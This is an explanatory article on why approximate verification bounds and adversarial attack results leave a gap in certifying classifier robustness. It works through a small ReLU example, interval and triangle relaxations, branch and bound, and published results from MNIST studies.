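# The gap between approximate and exact robustness bounds in the security certification of machine learning models

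## What robustness bounds prove and where the gap comes from

A classifier, a machine learning model that sorts inputs into classes, can label an input correctly but mislabel a near-copy of it. Researchers call the near-copy an adversarial example if someone made it to cause the error, for instance by changing a photograph's pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Robustness verification tries to prove that, for a particular model and input, no such near-copy exists within stated limits. The result is often inconclusive. Out of 1,000 test inputs, a check might prove 600 safe, show that the model fails on 250 and leave 150 undecided. Any claim about the model's security then depends on how one treats the 150, since some may be vulnerable to an attack that nobody has tried, while others may be safe but the method of proof was too imprecise to show it.

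### The budget, the margin and the exact bound

An attacker who could change an input without limit would always succeed, since enough changes turn any photograph into any other. Robustness analysis therefore sets a perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make to an input, measured in a stated norm (a rule for measuring the size of a change). The ℓ∞ norm measures the largest change to any single coordinate, so with pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.1, every pixel may change by up to 0.1, independently and at the same time. The ℓ2 norm measures the straight-line distance between the original and changed inputs. The same ε allows very different changes under these two norms, so a robustness figure means little without the norm. The budget is one part of the threat model, which specifies everything the attacker may change, know and try.

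A classifier computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, define the margin at an input x with correct class y as

μ(x) = min over k ≠ y of [ f_y(x) − f_k(x) ],

the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. The prediction holds while the margin stays positive. The exact bound is the smallest margin over all permitted changes to a starting input x₀:

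μ* = min { μ(x) : ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε }.

If μ* is positive, no attacker within the budget can change the label, and if it is negative, at least one permitted perturbation does. Some researchers subtract in the opposite order. In *Cascading Robustness Verification*, Maleki and Adibi (2026) look for the largest amount by which a wrong class's score can exceed the right one's, so their proofs yield upper bounds, while those of Troxell and colleagues yield lower bounds. The two conventions are equivalent, but a reader moving between papers can easily confuse the direction of the bound.

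### Approaching the bound from both sides

Computing μ* can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network, so people usually compute a lower and an upper bound on it instead, which is faster.

The upper bound comes from an attack. The margin at any permitted input is at least the minimum, μ*, so it is an upper bound on μ*. An attack program searches for inputs that lower this bound. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts from a permitted point and repeatedly steps in the direction in which the margin falls fastest, moving the point back inside the budget whenever it leaves. If the margin drops below zero, the program has found a counterexample, which proves that the model is not robust within the budget. If it never does, the search has shown only that the points it visited are not counterexamples. *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) points out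 that these searches are local and can stop at a local minimum far from the lowest point.

The lower number comes from a verifier. Many verifiers replace the set of outputs that the network can produce with a larger set that is easier to search, and find the smallest margin in that larger set. Enlarging a set can't raise its minimum, so the result, called the approximate bound, is at most μ*. A positive bound proves robustness, but a negative one is inconclusive because the point with the negative margin may be in the added part of the set, which the network can't produce from any real input.

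The distance between the two numbers is the verification gap for that input. If the whole gap lies above zero, the input is safe and only the size of its safety margin is uncertain. If zero falls inside the gap, the input stays undecided. Li and colleagues observe that a relaxation alone does not show how far its bound is below the true minimum, which leaves many cases with the status "unknown".

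A verifier can answer safe, unsafe or unknown. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines a verifier as sound if every input it declares safe is safe. This definition treats the network as a mathematical function computed in exact arithmetic, which is an idealisation. A complete verifier, in the usual sense, always returns a proof or a counterexample given enough time, while an incomplete one may return "unknown" because its bound is too loose. A tool can be both sound and complete. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), the developers of PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, claim both properties for a common type of network.

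"Complete" has another meaning that can mislead. Szász and colleagues apply the word to any method that declares every safe input safe. An attack that returns "safe" whenever it finds no counterexample meets this definition, even though it also declares unsafe inputs safe when it fails to break them. A buyer who reads that a tool is complete should check which definition its maker uses.

A complete verifier can also end without a verdict, as an incomplete one can, if it runs out of time. VNN-COMP, the annual contest for these tools, limits the total running time on a benchmark to six hours, or 3.6 minutes per image for a set of 100 images. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the organisers award 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and nothing for a timeout or an "unknown", and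 they deduct 150 for a wrong answer. The organisers generally do not know the true answers. When tools disagree, they require the tool that claims a violation to prove it, because anyone can check a counterexample by running the network.

A certificate is the guarantee that a sound verifier gives for one input or one model. It is a theorem that the network's label does not change within a given ε in a given norm. Certification is an institution's decision that a product meets a requirement, though researchers often use the word for both. Ladner and colleagues call formal guarantees "essential for certification and reliability" in safety-critical applications, which suggests that an institution needs the guarantee before it can decide. The decision also depends on matters that no theorem about the network covers, starting with whether the chosen ε reflects what a real attacker could do.

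### A network worked by hand

A model with a single input number is enough to show where the loss arises. Let the starting input be x₀ = 0 and the budget ε = 1, so that the attacker may pick any x in [−1, 1], and let the margin be

m(x) = 0.2 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5).

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, is a common nonlinear step in neural networks. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

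The exact bound is the smallest margin over the allowed inputs. For x below 0, both ReLUs output zero and the margin is 0.2. Between 0 and 0.5, only the first is active, and the margin rises from 0.2 to 0.7. Above 0.5, both grow at the same rate and their growth cancels, so the margin stays at 0.7. The exact bound is therefore 0.2, and the input is safe because this is positive.

The result of an attack on this model depends on where it starts. From x = 0.3, PGD follows the slope down to the level stretch at the bottom and returns 0.2, which is the exact bound. From x = 0.8, it starts on the upper plateau, where the slope is zero, so it doesn't move and returns 0.7. Both values are valid upper bounds, but 0.7 is loose, so testers restart attacks from many points.

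Now the proof side. Interval bound propagation is, according to De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, the least expensive incomplete verifier. It carries a range of values through the network one operation at a time. For a weighted sum, the lowest possible total takes the low end of every term with a positive weight and the high end of every term with a negative weight. ReLU never decreases, so one simply applies it to both ends of a range. On the small model:

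- x lies in [−1, 1], so ReLU(x) lies in [0, 1].
- x − 0.5 lies in [−1.5, 0.5], so ReLU(x − 0.5) lies in [0, 0.5].
- The margin is therefore at least 0.2 + 0 − 0.5 = −0.3.

The answer is "unknown". An output of −0.3 would require the first ReLU to be 0 and the second to be 0.5. These values can't occur together, because the first is 0 only when x is at most 0, and within the budget the second is 0.5 only when x = 1. Interval arithmetic keeps the range of each quantity but ignores that both depend on the same x. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) calls this the dependency problem, in which the method treats each appearance of a variable in a computation as a separate variable. A simple example, from *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022), is x − x with x in [0, 1]. The true value is always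 0, but interval arithmetic returns [−1, 1].

A convex relaxation keeps more. It replaces each nonlinear step with a larger, simpler set of possible values, one without dents or holes, over which a computer can minimise quickly. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, credit the usual relaxation for ReLU to Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*. Suppose that the number z entering a ReLU lies between l and u, with l below zero and u above it. The graph of the ReLU over that range is a line with one bend, and the smallest convex region around a bent line is a triangle. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018) gives its three sides, for an output a:

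a ≥ 0,  a ≥ z,  a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

If the range does not cross zero, the ReLU is a straight line over that range and the relaxation is exact. A ReLU whose range crosses zero is called "unstable". Both ReLUs in the small model are unstable.

Write a for the first ReLU and b for the second. The margin is 0.2 + a − b, so its minimum needs the smallest a and the largest b. The two lower sides of the first triangle give a ≥ max(0, x). For the second ReLU, l = −1.5 and u = 0.5, and the upper side gives

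b ≤ 0.5 · (x − 0.5 + 1.5)/2 = 0.25(x + 1).

Together, these give a lower bound on the margin of 0.2 + max(0, x) − 0.25(x + 1). This expression decreases until x = 0 and then increases as −0.05 + 0.75x, so its minimum is −0.05. That is much better than −0.3, but it is negative, so the answer is still "unknown".

The relaxation attains this bound at x = 0, a = 0, b = 0.25. It uses the same x for both ReLUs, so it keeps the dependence between them that interval arithmetic drops. But it loses the bend in the ReLU. At x = 0 the second ReLU is exactly 0, while the triangle allows any value from 0 to 0.25.

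Fast tools often simplify further by replacing the two lower sides with a single line, a ≥ αx, where the slope α is between 0 and 1. They can then express the bound on each unit in terms of earlier units and substitute backwards to the input. *On Optimizing Back-Substitution Methods for Neural Network Verification* (2022) works through an example with α = 0 and notes that other values are possible. The choice of α affects the bound, which in the small model is −0.05 − |α − 0.25|. A slope of 0 gives −0.3, no better than intervals, a slope of 1 gives −0.8, and only a slope of 0.25 recovers −0.05. The tool α,β-CROWN, which took first place in the 2025 and 2026 competitions, improves its bounds by numerical optimisation. Two sound verifiers of the same family can therefore return quite different, but valid, lower bounds for the same network and input.

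Splitting the range [−1, 1] at x = 0 restores the bend in the first ReLU. On the left piece, both ReLUs are inactive and the margin is exactly 0.2. On the right piece, the first ReLU is always active, so a = x, and x − 0.5 now lies in [−0.5, 0.5], which tightens the upper side of the second triangle to b ≤ 0.5x. The margin there is at least 0.2 + x − 0.5x = 0.2 + 0.5x, which is never below 0.2. The margin is therefore at least 0.2 on both pieces, which certifies the input. Verifiers automate this method, called branch and bound. They split an undecided problem, bound each piece, and repeat until every piece is settled or time runs out.

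The location of the cut matters. Cutting at 0 does not improve the bound from plain interval arithmetic, which still pairs a = 0 with b = 0.5 on [0, 1] and returns −0.3. With a cut at 0.5, interval arithmetic alone is enough to prove that the margin is positive. On [−1, 0.5], the second ReLU is zero, so the margin is at least 0.2. On [0.5, 1], the first ReLU is at least 0.5 and the second is at most 0.5, so the margin is again at least 0.2.

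One can also measure the gap by how large the budget ε can grow before a method stops proving safety. Once ε exceeds 0.5, interval arithmetic gives the bound 0.7 − ε, which reaches zero at ε = 0.7, and the triangle gives 0.45 − ε/2, which reaches zero at ε = 0.9. The true margin is at least 0.2 for every x, so an exact bound would prove safety for any ε.

| Method | Bound at ε = 1 | Answer at ε = 1 | Budgets for which it proves safety |
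|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | −0.3 | unknown | ε below 0.7 |
| Triangle relaxation | −0.05 | unknown | ε below 0.9 |
| Triangle relaxation, split at x = 0 | 0.2 | safe | any ε |

### The same loss in larger networks

The small model is a special case of a construction that Troxell and colleagues use to test verifiers. Two ReLUs receive the same number s, one shifted by b and the other by a smaller amount c. Since ReLU never decreases, ReLU(s + b) − ReLU(s + c) is never negative. A network that adds up many such differences and a positive constant therefore always has a positive output, so it is provably safe however large it is. A relaxation that handles the two ReLUs independently may still return a negative bound. Troxell and colleagues built 46 of these cases as image-processing networks and gave five leading verifiers ten minutes on each. Each verifier solved between 31 and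 36 of them. All 46 were safe by construction, so the 10 to 15 that each verifier missed are due entirely to the verification gap. Failures on an ordinary benchmark can't be attributed this way, because nobody knows the correct answers in advance.

Another of their constructions pairs ReLUs so that at least one of the two is active at every input. A relaxation that handles them separately allows each to be zero, so it may also admit the impossible case in which both are. The tools differed far more on this construction. Of 14 such cases, all of them safe, PyRAT solved 14, α,β-CROWN 13, NeuralSAT 6 and Marabou 2. The fifth tool, nnenum, could not process the networks. An auditor who ran only Marabou would therefore have failed to verify 12 safe cases that PyRAT verified.

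Troxell and colleagues also propose measuring how loose an interval bound is by subtracting it from the lowest margin found by sampling, then dividing by the absolute value of that margin. For the hand-worked model this gives (0.2 + 0.3)/0.2 = 2.5. For the last 16 cases of a standard benchmark of digit-reading networks it exceeds 200,000. Depth is one likely reason the value gets so large. The triangle for a ReLU depends on the range [l, u] of its input, which is itself estimated from the earlier layers. A loose range in an early layer gives a wide triangle, which makes the ranges in later layers looser. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* similarly criticizes Ehlers's original method for taking its ranges from naive interval arithmetic, which badly overestimated them.

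No convex relaxation of a single ReLU can be tighter than the triangle, because the triangle is the smallest convex region that contains the graph. Salman and colleagues used more than 22 CPU-years to solve the best relaxation that treats the nonlinear steps one at a time to optimality, on networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). It barely improved on existing bounds that take less computation. The smallest perturbation with which PGD could break an input was still 1.5 to 5 times as large as the largest perturbation for which the relaxation could prove the input safe. The true threshold lies between the two. The loss comes from treating the nonlinear steps separately, as in the hand-worked model. There, the convex region around all the joint values of x, a and b would have given exactly 0.2. For a network of realistic size, that joint region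 is too complicated to write down.

The gap also depends on the network, and training can change it. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) acknowledge that the interval bound "can be quite weak for general networks", then train networks using that bound until it becomes tight for them. De Palma notes that this training lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. He also notes that networks trained only to resist attacks tend to resist them well, but verifiers fail to certify them in reasonable time. A wide gap may therefore mean a weak model, a coarse verifier, or a robust model not trained for verification, and the width alone does not show which.

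### From one input to a test set

Evidence about a whole model comes from repeating the check over a test set. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and the verifier proves safe within the budget. Empirical robust accuracy is the share that the model classifies correctly and that survive the attacks tried. True robust accuracy, the share that no permitted change can break, lies between them:

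certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy.

For the 1,000 inputs at the start, the floor is 60% and the ceiling is 75%. The verification gap is the difference of 15 percentage points, which corresponds to the 150 undecided inputs. A tighter verifier raises the floor, and a stronger attack lowers the ceiling without making the model any worse. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) stresses that a lower figure from a stronger attack is a tighter estimate of the same quantity.

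Maleki and Adibi report a case on MNIST in which attacks showed that at most 48% of the inputs were robust. A fast verifier based on linear constraints certified 14%, and a slower one based on semidefinite programming, which is usually a tighter relaxation, certified 22%. Running the fast verifier first and the slow one on the remaining inputs certified 36%, and took 72 minutes rather than the 156 the slow one needed alone. This reduced the gap from 34 points for the fast verifier alone to 12, without changing the model or the attack. Since 14 and 22 add up to 36, the two verifiers must have certified almost entirely different inputs, if all the shares refer to the same test set. Maleki and Adibi explain that the slow verifier often failed to converge, and that neither verifier matched the way the network was trained.

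Papers use different terms and denominators for the lower and upper bounds, so comparing them takes care. Maleki and Adibi call the certified share "empirical robust accuracy", the reverse of the usage in, for example, *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025), where the empirical figure is the upper bound. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) counts certified accuracy over all inputs but empirical robustness only over those the model classified correctly before any attack, and warns of the mismatch. This mismatch can make the gap look larger than it is. Suppose that 100 of the 250 failures among the 1,000 inputs were plain misclassifications and attacks caused the other 150. Then 750 of the 900 correctly classified inputs survived, or 83%. Compared with a certified accuracy of 60%,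 that suggests a gap of 23 points, but the real gap is 15 points because only 75% of all inputs survived.

Comparing the floor and ceiling can also reveal errors. If the certified figure is higher than the empirical one on the same inputs, the verifier is unsound or someone has miscounted. Finding them in the expected order is weaker evidence that the results are correct, since an unsound verifier can go unnoticed if the attacks are too weak to contradict it.

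The verification gap differs from sampling error, though reports give both as a range of percentages. Each test input is either safe or breakable, and the gap is the share for which nobody knows which. Sampling error arises because the test set is only a sample of the inputs the model will receive in use, so it exists even when every test input has a verdict. For n inputs drawn at random, an observed share p has a 95% margin of error of roughly 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n). Had Maleki and Adibi's 36% and 48% come from 100 images, each would be uncertain by nearly 10 points in either direction, and a cautious range for future inputs would be about 27% to 58%. With 10,000 images, the range would be about 35% to 49%, and nearly all of it would be verification gap, which more images of the same kind would not reduce.

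## The case that a wide interval leaves a security claim undecided

Certification is a yes-or-no decision. Suppose an institution requires at least 60% of test inputs to stay correctly classified under every change within a stated budget. A model with a certified accuracy of 65% meets the requirement, and a model with an empirical robust accuracy of 55% fails it. But if a model's certified accuracy is 40% and its empirical robust accuracy is 80%, it may or may not meet the requirement. On one view, nobody can credibly certify such a model or call it insecure until the gap is narrowed.

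It is unsafe to assume that the inputs a verifier cannot prove safe resemble those it can, although a pollster may be able to make a similar assumption about people who do not reply to a survey. An attacker can search for a breakable input instead of picking one at random, and can reuse it as often as it works. The unproven inputs also tend to be more fragile. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (2018) reports that when a digit-reading network trained to resist PGD was attacked at ε = 0.1, the margin averaged 4.5 on the inputs that the verifier could prove safe and 1.2 on the rest. Many of the unproven inputs had margins so small that a stronger attack might break them.

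The verifier's lower bound and the attack's upper bound are certain for the inputs tested, but neither method assigns probabilities to the values in between. The interval therefore gives no reason to treat the midpoint, or any other value inside it, as an estimate of the true robust accuracy.

### How large the gap was in 2019

Much of the evidence for this view comes from the experiment by Salman and colleagues. Researchers had published a series of fast verifiers, some tighter than others, and it was unclear whether further refinement would close the gap. Salman and colleagues showed that these verifiers all relax a network one layer at a time, and that no method of this kind can exceed a certain limit. Some of the verifiers solve the dual problem, which means they search for the highest value that provably stays below every possible margin, rather than for the lowest margin itself. They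 also proved that, for ReLU and several other common nonlinear steps, the same limit holds even when the dual is applied to the original network without relaxing it first.

They then computed the limit itself. For each unit, layer by layer, they solved separate optimisation problems to find the narrowest input range that the relaxation allows, instead of relying on the rough ranges that fast verifiers use. They used these ranges to bound the margin against each wrong class. Since this method takes no computational shortcuts within the relaxation, they cannot explain the remaining gap. They estimated that, at ten seconds per problem, a network with 10,000 units would need about 11 days of computing for ten images. The experiment used 22 CPU-years to solve around 100 million such problems on a cluster of 1,000 machines, which is more computation than most users could run.

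The finding that PGD needed 1.5 to 5 times the proven budget covers networks with ordinary or adversarial training (training on inputs that an attack has altered), and it rests on ten MNIST images per network. One of the widest gaps was in a network with nine hidden layers of 500 units, trained to withstand ε = 0.1. The proven budget averaged 0.0285, or about 7 of the 255 steps between black and white, while PGD needed 0.129, or about 33 steps. The training budget of 0.1 lies between the two, so these results do not show whether the network withstands the perturbations it was trained to withstand.

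The ratio stayed below 1.5 on MNIST networks trained with a relaxation-based bound. On CIFAR-10 it was roughly 1.5 to 2 for every training method. These ratios come from only ten images per network, so they are less reliable than the results on the MNIST test set.

The 2019 figures are out of date, because later methods overcome this limit by relating the units of a layer to one another or by splitting the problem into cases. The figures still show how a wide interval leaves a security claim undecided.

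### A requirement of 60%

Salman and colleagues also ran an exact solver on the test set, which treats each ReLU as a choice between "on" and "off" and searches the combinations. The solver is complete, but they stopped it after an hour, so for many networks it also returned an interval. They report error rates, which the table below converts to accuracies by subtracting them from 100.

| Network | ε | Survives PGD | Proven by the best layer-wise relaxation | Exact solver |
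|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOR-MLP-B | 0.02 | 89.9% | 73.6% | 86.5% to 89.8% |
| NOR-MLP-B | 0.03 | 79.6% | 34.3% | 51.3% to 79.6% |
| NOR-MLP-B | 0.05 | 46.6% | 2.1% | 6.0% to 46.6% |
| ADV-MLP-A | 0.1 | 88.5% | 39.9% | 69.2% to 85.6% |
| LPD-MLP-B | 0.1 | 86.6% | 82.8% | 85.6% |

The prefix in each network's name indicates how it was trained. NOR means ordinary training, ADV means adversarial training, and LPD means training with a relaxation-based bound. MLP-A has one hidden layer of 500 units and MLP-B has two hidden layers of 100 units each, so all of these networks are tiny by present standards.

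NOR-MLP-B labels 98% of unaltered digits correctly. Under a PGD attack at ε = 0.03, it still labels 79.6% correctly, which suggests that it comfortably meets a 60% requirement. But the best relaxation proves robustness for only 34.3% of the digits, too few to support a pass. The exact solver raises this lower bound to 51.3% and reduces the upper bound by less than 0.1 percentage points, so 60% still lies between them. The solver could not decide about 2,800 of the 10,000 test images. At an hour each, that is nearly four months of computing on a single machine.

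The same network is easy to judge at other budgets. At ε = 0.02, the relaxation alone proves 73.6%, so the network passes. At ε = 0.05, the attack alone lowers the upper bound to 46.6%, so the network fails, even though the solver's interval is 41 points wide. A wide interval therefore prevents a decision only when the requirement falls inside it. Salman and colleagues similarly concede that applications differ in how tight a verification they need, so the limit may be a problem for some and not for others.

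This concession weakens the claim that a wide gap always prevents certification, but a serious practical problem remains. The wider the interval, the more requirements fall inside it. For NOR-MLP-B at ε = 0.03, the relaxation and the attack leave every requirement between 34.3% and 79.6% undecided. An institution should set its requirement in advance, but it cannot know then whether the available tools will determine if the model meets it.

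### Two networks in opposite order

Buyers often want to know which of two models is safer, and a wide interval can leave that undecided even when no threshold is involved. At ε = 0.1, ADV-MLP-A survives PGD on 88.5% of inputs and LPD-MLP-B on 86.6%, which makes the adversarially trained ADV-MLP-A look slightly safer. The best relaxation proves robustness on 39.9% of inputs for ADV-MLP-A and 82.8% for LPD-MLP-B, which makes LPD-MLP-B look safer by 43 points.

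The solver's results show that both rankings are misleading. For LPD-MLP-B, it determined whether every input was robust, giving a true robust accuracy of 85.55%. For ADV-MLP-A, it found counterexamples that PGD had missed on 2.85% of inputs, or 285 images. These lowered the upper bound on the model's robust accuracy to 85.64% and eliminated almost all of its lead under PGD. ADV-MLP-A is at most 0.09 points better than LPD-MLP-B, or nine images, and could be up to 16 points worse.

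The 43-point lead in the other direction arose mostly because the verifier was too loose. *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (2020) applies a tighter relaxation to what appears to be ADV-MLP-A and proves 85.2% of 500 test images safe. Given a sampling error of about 3 points, the two networks cannot be distinguished in robustness. A buyer in 2019 who chose between them by the share of images proven safe would have inferred a large difference in security, though there was probably almost none.

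### One network in four studies

ADV-MLP-A seems to appear in four studies under different names. Three of them describe a network with one hidden layer of 500 units. The 2020 study gives only a rough size for its fully connected networks, about 1,000 activations each, but it reprints the solver result of Salman and colleagues as a result for its own network. The identification is not certain. Salman and colleagues say that the network's training used PGD, while the 2018 study and Maleki and colleagues describe training with a semidefinite bound, and the 2020 study's name for its network, MLP-SDP, points the same way. If it is the same network, the four studies give these results at ε = 0.1:

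| Study | Linear relaxation | Semidefinite relaxation | Other proof | Survives PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* | 3% | 80% | 65% (bound on the gradient) | 85% |
| Salman and colleagues | 40% | – | 69% (exact solver) | 88% |
| *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* | 40% | 85% | – | 86% |
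| Maleki and colleagues | 42% | 88% | – | 90% |

The attack figures differ by at most 5 points, while the shares of inputs proven robust range from 3% to 88%. All of these proofs can be valid, but readers can infer little about this network's robustness from a certified accuracy reported without its verifier.

Naming the type of verifier is not enough either. In a network with a single hidden layer, interval arithmetic gives the exact range of every ReLU's input, so the linear relaxation has one best value and different programs should find it. Yet with this relaxation the 2018 study proves 3% and the others about 40%, a difference far too large to be sampling error. The set-up may have differed, for example in whether the attacker could push a pixel beyond pure black or white. A certifier would need such details to reproduce a figure.

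Maleki and colleagues also varied the budget for this network, which they call Grad-NN, and compared each verifier alone with their cascade of the two.

| ε | Linear | Semidefinite | Cascade | Survives PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 42% | 88% | 88% | 90% |
| 0.15 | 14% | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| 0.2 | 14% | 66% | 68% | 72% |
| 0.25 | 14% | 22% | 36% | 42% |

At ε = 0.15, the semidefinite verifier leaves no gap between the bounds, while the linear verifier leaves a gap of 70 points. If the requirement is 60%, an auditor using the linear verifier would report "undecided" at the three budgets below ε = 0.25, while one using the semidefinite verifier would report a pass at all three. Both would report a failure at ε = 0.25, where the attack alone is enough to show it. Running time may determine which verifier an auditor uses, since the semidefinite one took an average of five and a half hours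 per image at ε = 0.1.

These percentages are all even, which would fit a sample of 50 images and a sampling error of about 8 to 14 points on each. Sampling error affects comparisons between verifiers less if each verifier ran on the same images. The study's introduction also gives the ceiling at ε = 0.25 as 48%, but its detailed results have PGD succeeding on 58% of inputs, which implies the 42% in the table. With a 42% ceiling, the cascade leaves a gap of 6 points rather than 12.

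Maleki and colleagues also tested LP-NN, a network trained with a linear relaxation. At ε = 0.1, the linear verifier proved 82% of its inputs robust, about twice the share for Grad-NN, though PGD broke slightly more inputs on LP-NN than on Grad-NN. The semidefinite results for the two networks are identical at every budget, including running times to a hundredth of a minute. Separate measurements are unlikely to agree so closely, so one set of numbers may have been entered in both columns. The comparison of Grad-NN under different verifiers does not depend on this.

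### "Not proven" and "unsafe"

Readers of a report that gives only the certified share may treat the rest as unsafe. Maleki and colleagues also label an input "non-robust" when no verifier in the cascade can prove it safe, although they explain elsewhere that such a failure may come from a loose relaxation. At ε = 0.1, 58% of Grad-NN's inputs would get this label if the linear verifier were used alone. The cascade proves most of these safe (46% of all inputs), so about four in five of the labels would be wrong.

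A small shortfall in one bound can leave a whole image unproven, as happened with a handwritten 8. Certifying an image for a network that classifies ten digits requires nine proofs, one against each wrong digit. A loose version of the semidefinite verifier proved eight of them, but its lower bound on the margin against the digit 2 was −0.04, so the image remained unproven. Adding constraints to the verifier, with the network and image unchanged, raised that bound to 0.18 and completed the proof.

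Mistaking "unproven" for "unsafe" can lead a certifier to reject a sound product. It can also leave real vulnerabilities uninvestigated, because developers who learn that most unproven inputs in a report were safe may dismiss all such results as a weakness of the tool.

Later proofs give some support to the optimistic reading that the true value lies near the attack ceiling. In 2019 the solver left 16 percentage points undecided for ADV-MLP-A. The proofs in the 2020 study come within about a point of the ceiling, so if the network is the same, nearly all of the undecided inputs were safe. But for NOR-MLP-B at ε = 0.05, the same verifier proved only 28.0% against a ceiling of 46.6%, which left nearly 19 points undecided. The ADV-MLP-A results do not show how many of those inputs are safe, because they come from a network on which the verifier worked well.

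Even specialists can confuse the proven share with the unproven share. The 2020 study gives 34.4% as the exact solver's proven share for another network, ADV-MLP-B, at ε = 0.1. In the original results of Salman and colleagues, the solver proved 65.6% and failed to prove 34.4%. The 2020 study apparently copied an error rate into a column of accuracies, which makes the solver look about half as effective as it was.

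### Reporting only one end

When the lower and upper bounds are far apart, a vendor can choose between very different figures, all of them true. For NOR-MLP-B at ε = 0.03, the vendor could advertise that 79.6% of inputs withstand a standard attack. A competitor could reply that the best relaxation proves only 34.3% of inputs robust, or cite the 24.2% from the fast verifier that Salman and colleagues used for comparison. The solver's figure is 51.3%. If the requirement is 60%, the product appears to pass only on the vendor's figure.

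*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) explains that researchers fix a budget and report the share of inputs that are both correctly classified and robust "to obtain a single figure of merit". It describes certified accuracy as both an estimate of that share and a lower bound on it. As an estimate, a lower bound is too low by an unknown amount, and the results for ADV-MLP-A show that this amount can exceed 40 points. The upper bound is too high by an unknown amount. Readers cannot work out one bound from the other. For example, ADV-MLP-A and LPD-MLP-B differ by 2 points in their upper bounds and by 43 points in certified accuracy.

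Reporting only the upper bound also rewards weak testing. Every counterexample lowers the figure, so a vendor gains by stopping the attack early, and a reader who sees only the result cannot tell a robust model from a weak attack. Even a serious attack can miss counterexamples. In the exact results for LPD-MLP-B, PGD's estimate was 1.1 to 2.6 points above the network's true robust accuracy at the four budgets from 0.1 to 0.4.

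PGD's 2.6-point error on LPD-MLP-B is small compared with the 45 points between the ceiling and the relaxation's floor for NOR-MLP-B, which is a fair argument for attack testing. However, the solver could finish on LPD-MLP-B because training had made that network easy to verify. It is not known whether PGD comes as close on the networks with wide intervals, where the solver runs out of time.

If vendors had to report the proven share, they could still choose the verifier. The 2018 study tested three networks at ε = 0.1, including one trained with a bound on the gradient and one trained with a linear relaxation. The gradient bound proves 65% of inputs robust for the first of these and 7% for the second, while the linear relaxation proves 3% and 78%. If rival vendors sold these two networks, each could publish sound results that show its own product far ahead. The semidefinite relaxation, which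 was not used to train either network, proves 80% for both.

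## The case for certifying on the proven lower bound alone

A certifier can avoid guessing about undecided inputs by counting them all as failures. A model then passes only if its certified accuracy meets the requirement, however well it withstands attacks. Engineers set load limits in much the same way. A bridge with a posted limit of 20 tonnes may well carry 30, so some lorries take unnecessary detours, but the limit puts nobody in danger. On this view, a loose bound can cause good models to be rejected but does not make anyone less safe.

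### Errors in one direction

The rule depends on soundness. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) stresses that the set a verifier searches must contain every output the network can produce, since a set that left some out would prove nothing. Maleki and Adibi make the same point in terms of errors, writing that a sound verifier can produce false negatives (robust inputs that it fails to prove robust) but not false positives.

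The proven lower bound on robust accuracy is enough for certification when the requirement is a minimum and the bound meets it. Undecided inputs can only raise the true robust accuracy above the bound, so nobody needs to know how many of them are safe.

The rule is much less useful for a model whose proven bound falls below the floor, because the shortfall may come from the verifier. It is also a poor way to rank models, as the false 43-point lead in the 2019 results showed. The comparison with load limits holds only if refusal is harmless. Closing a bridge removes the risk of collapse under traffic, but an institution that rejects a classifier usually uses something else instead, such as an older classifier, which may be worse.

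In *Understanding ReLU Network Robustness Through Test Set Certification Performance*, Franco, Lorenz and colleagues measured how many correct and incorrect predictions are rejected when a system checks each prediction in use. The correct label is unknown at that point, so the verifier checks only whether the predicted label is stable. On small networks that classify ten kinds of traffic sign, requiring stability under a modest perturbation removed about 75% of the misclassified images and about 11% of the correctly classified ones. In their numerical example, correct predictions fall from about 90% of images to 80%, and wrong ones from 8% to 2%. If a system ignored uncertified predictions, 2 of every 82 predictions it used would therefore be wrong.

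Those 2 readings are wrong but stable, and a stable wrong label can be certified as easily as a right one. Franco and colleagues also prove that ReLU networks give certifiable predictions on inputs far enough from the training data. Certified accuracy on a labelled test set excludes wrong predictions, but a deployed system has no labels to identify them.

### Training a network for the verifier

A developer whose model misses the floor can look for a tighter verifier or change the network. Certified training changes the network.

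Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong its scores are. The usual loss, cross-entropy, depends only on the margins m_k between the correct class and each wrong class k:

loss = log(1 + Σ exp(−m_k)).

The loss falls as the margins grow. Ideally, training for robustness would minimise the worst loss over all permitted changes to each training image. Computing that loss is as hard as computing the exact bound, so researchers train on a substitute.

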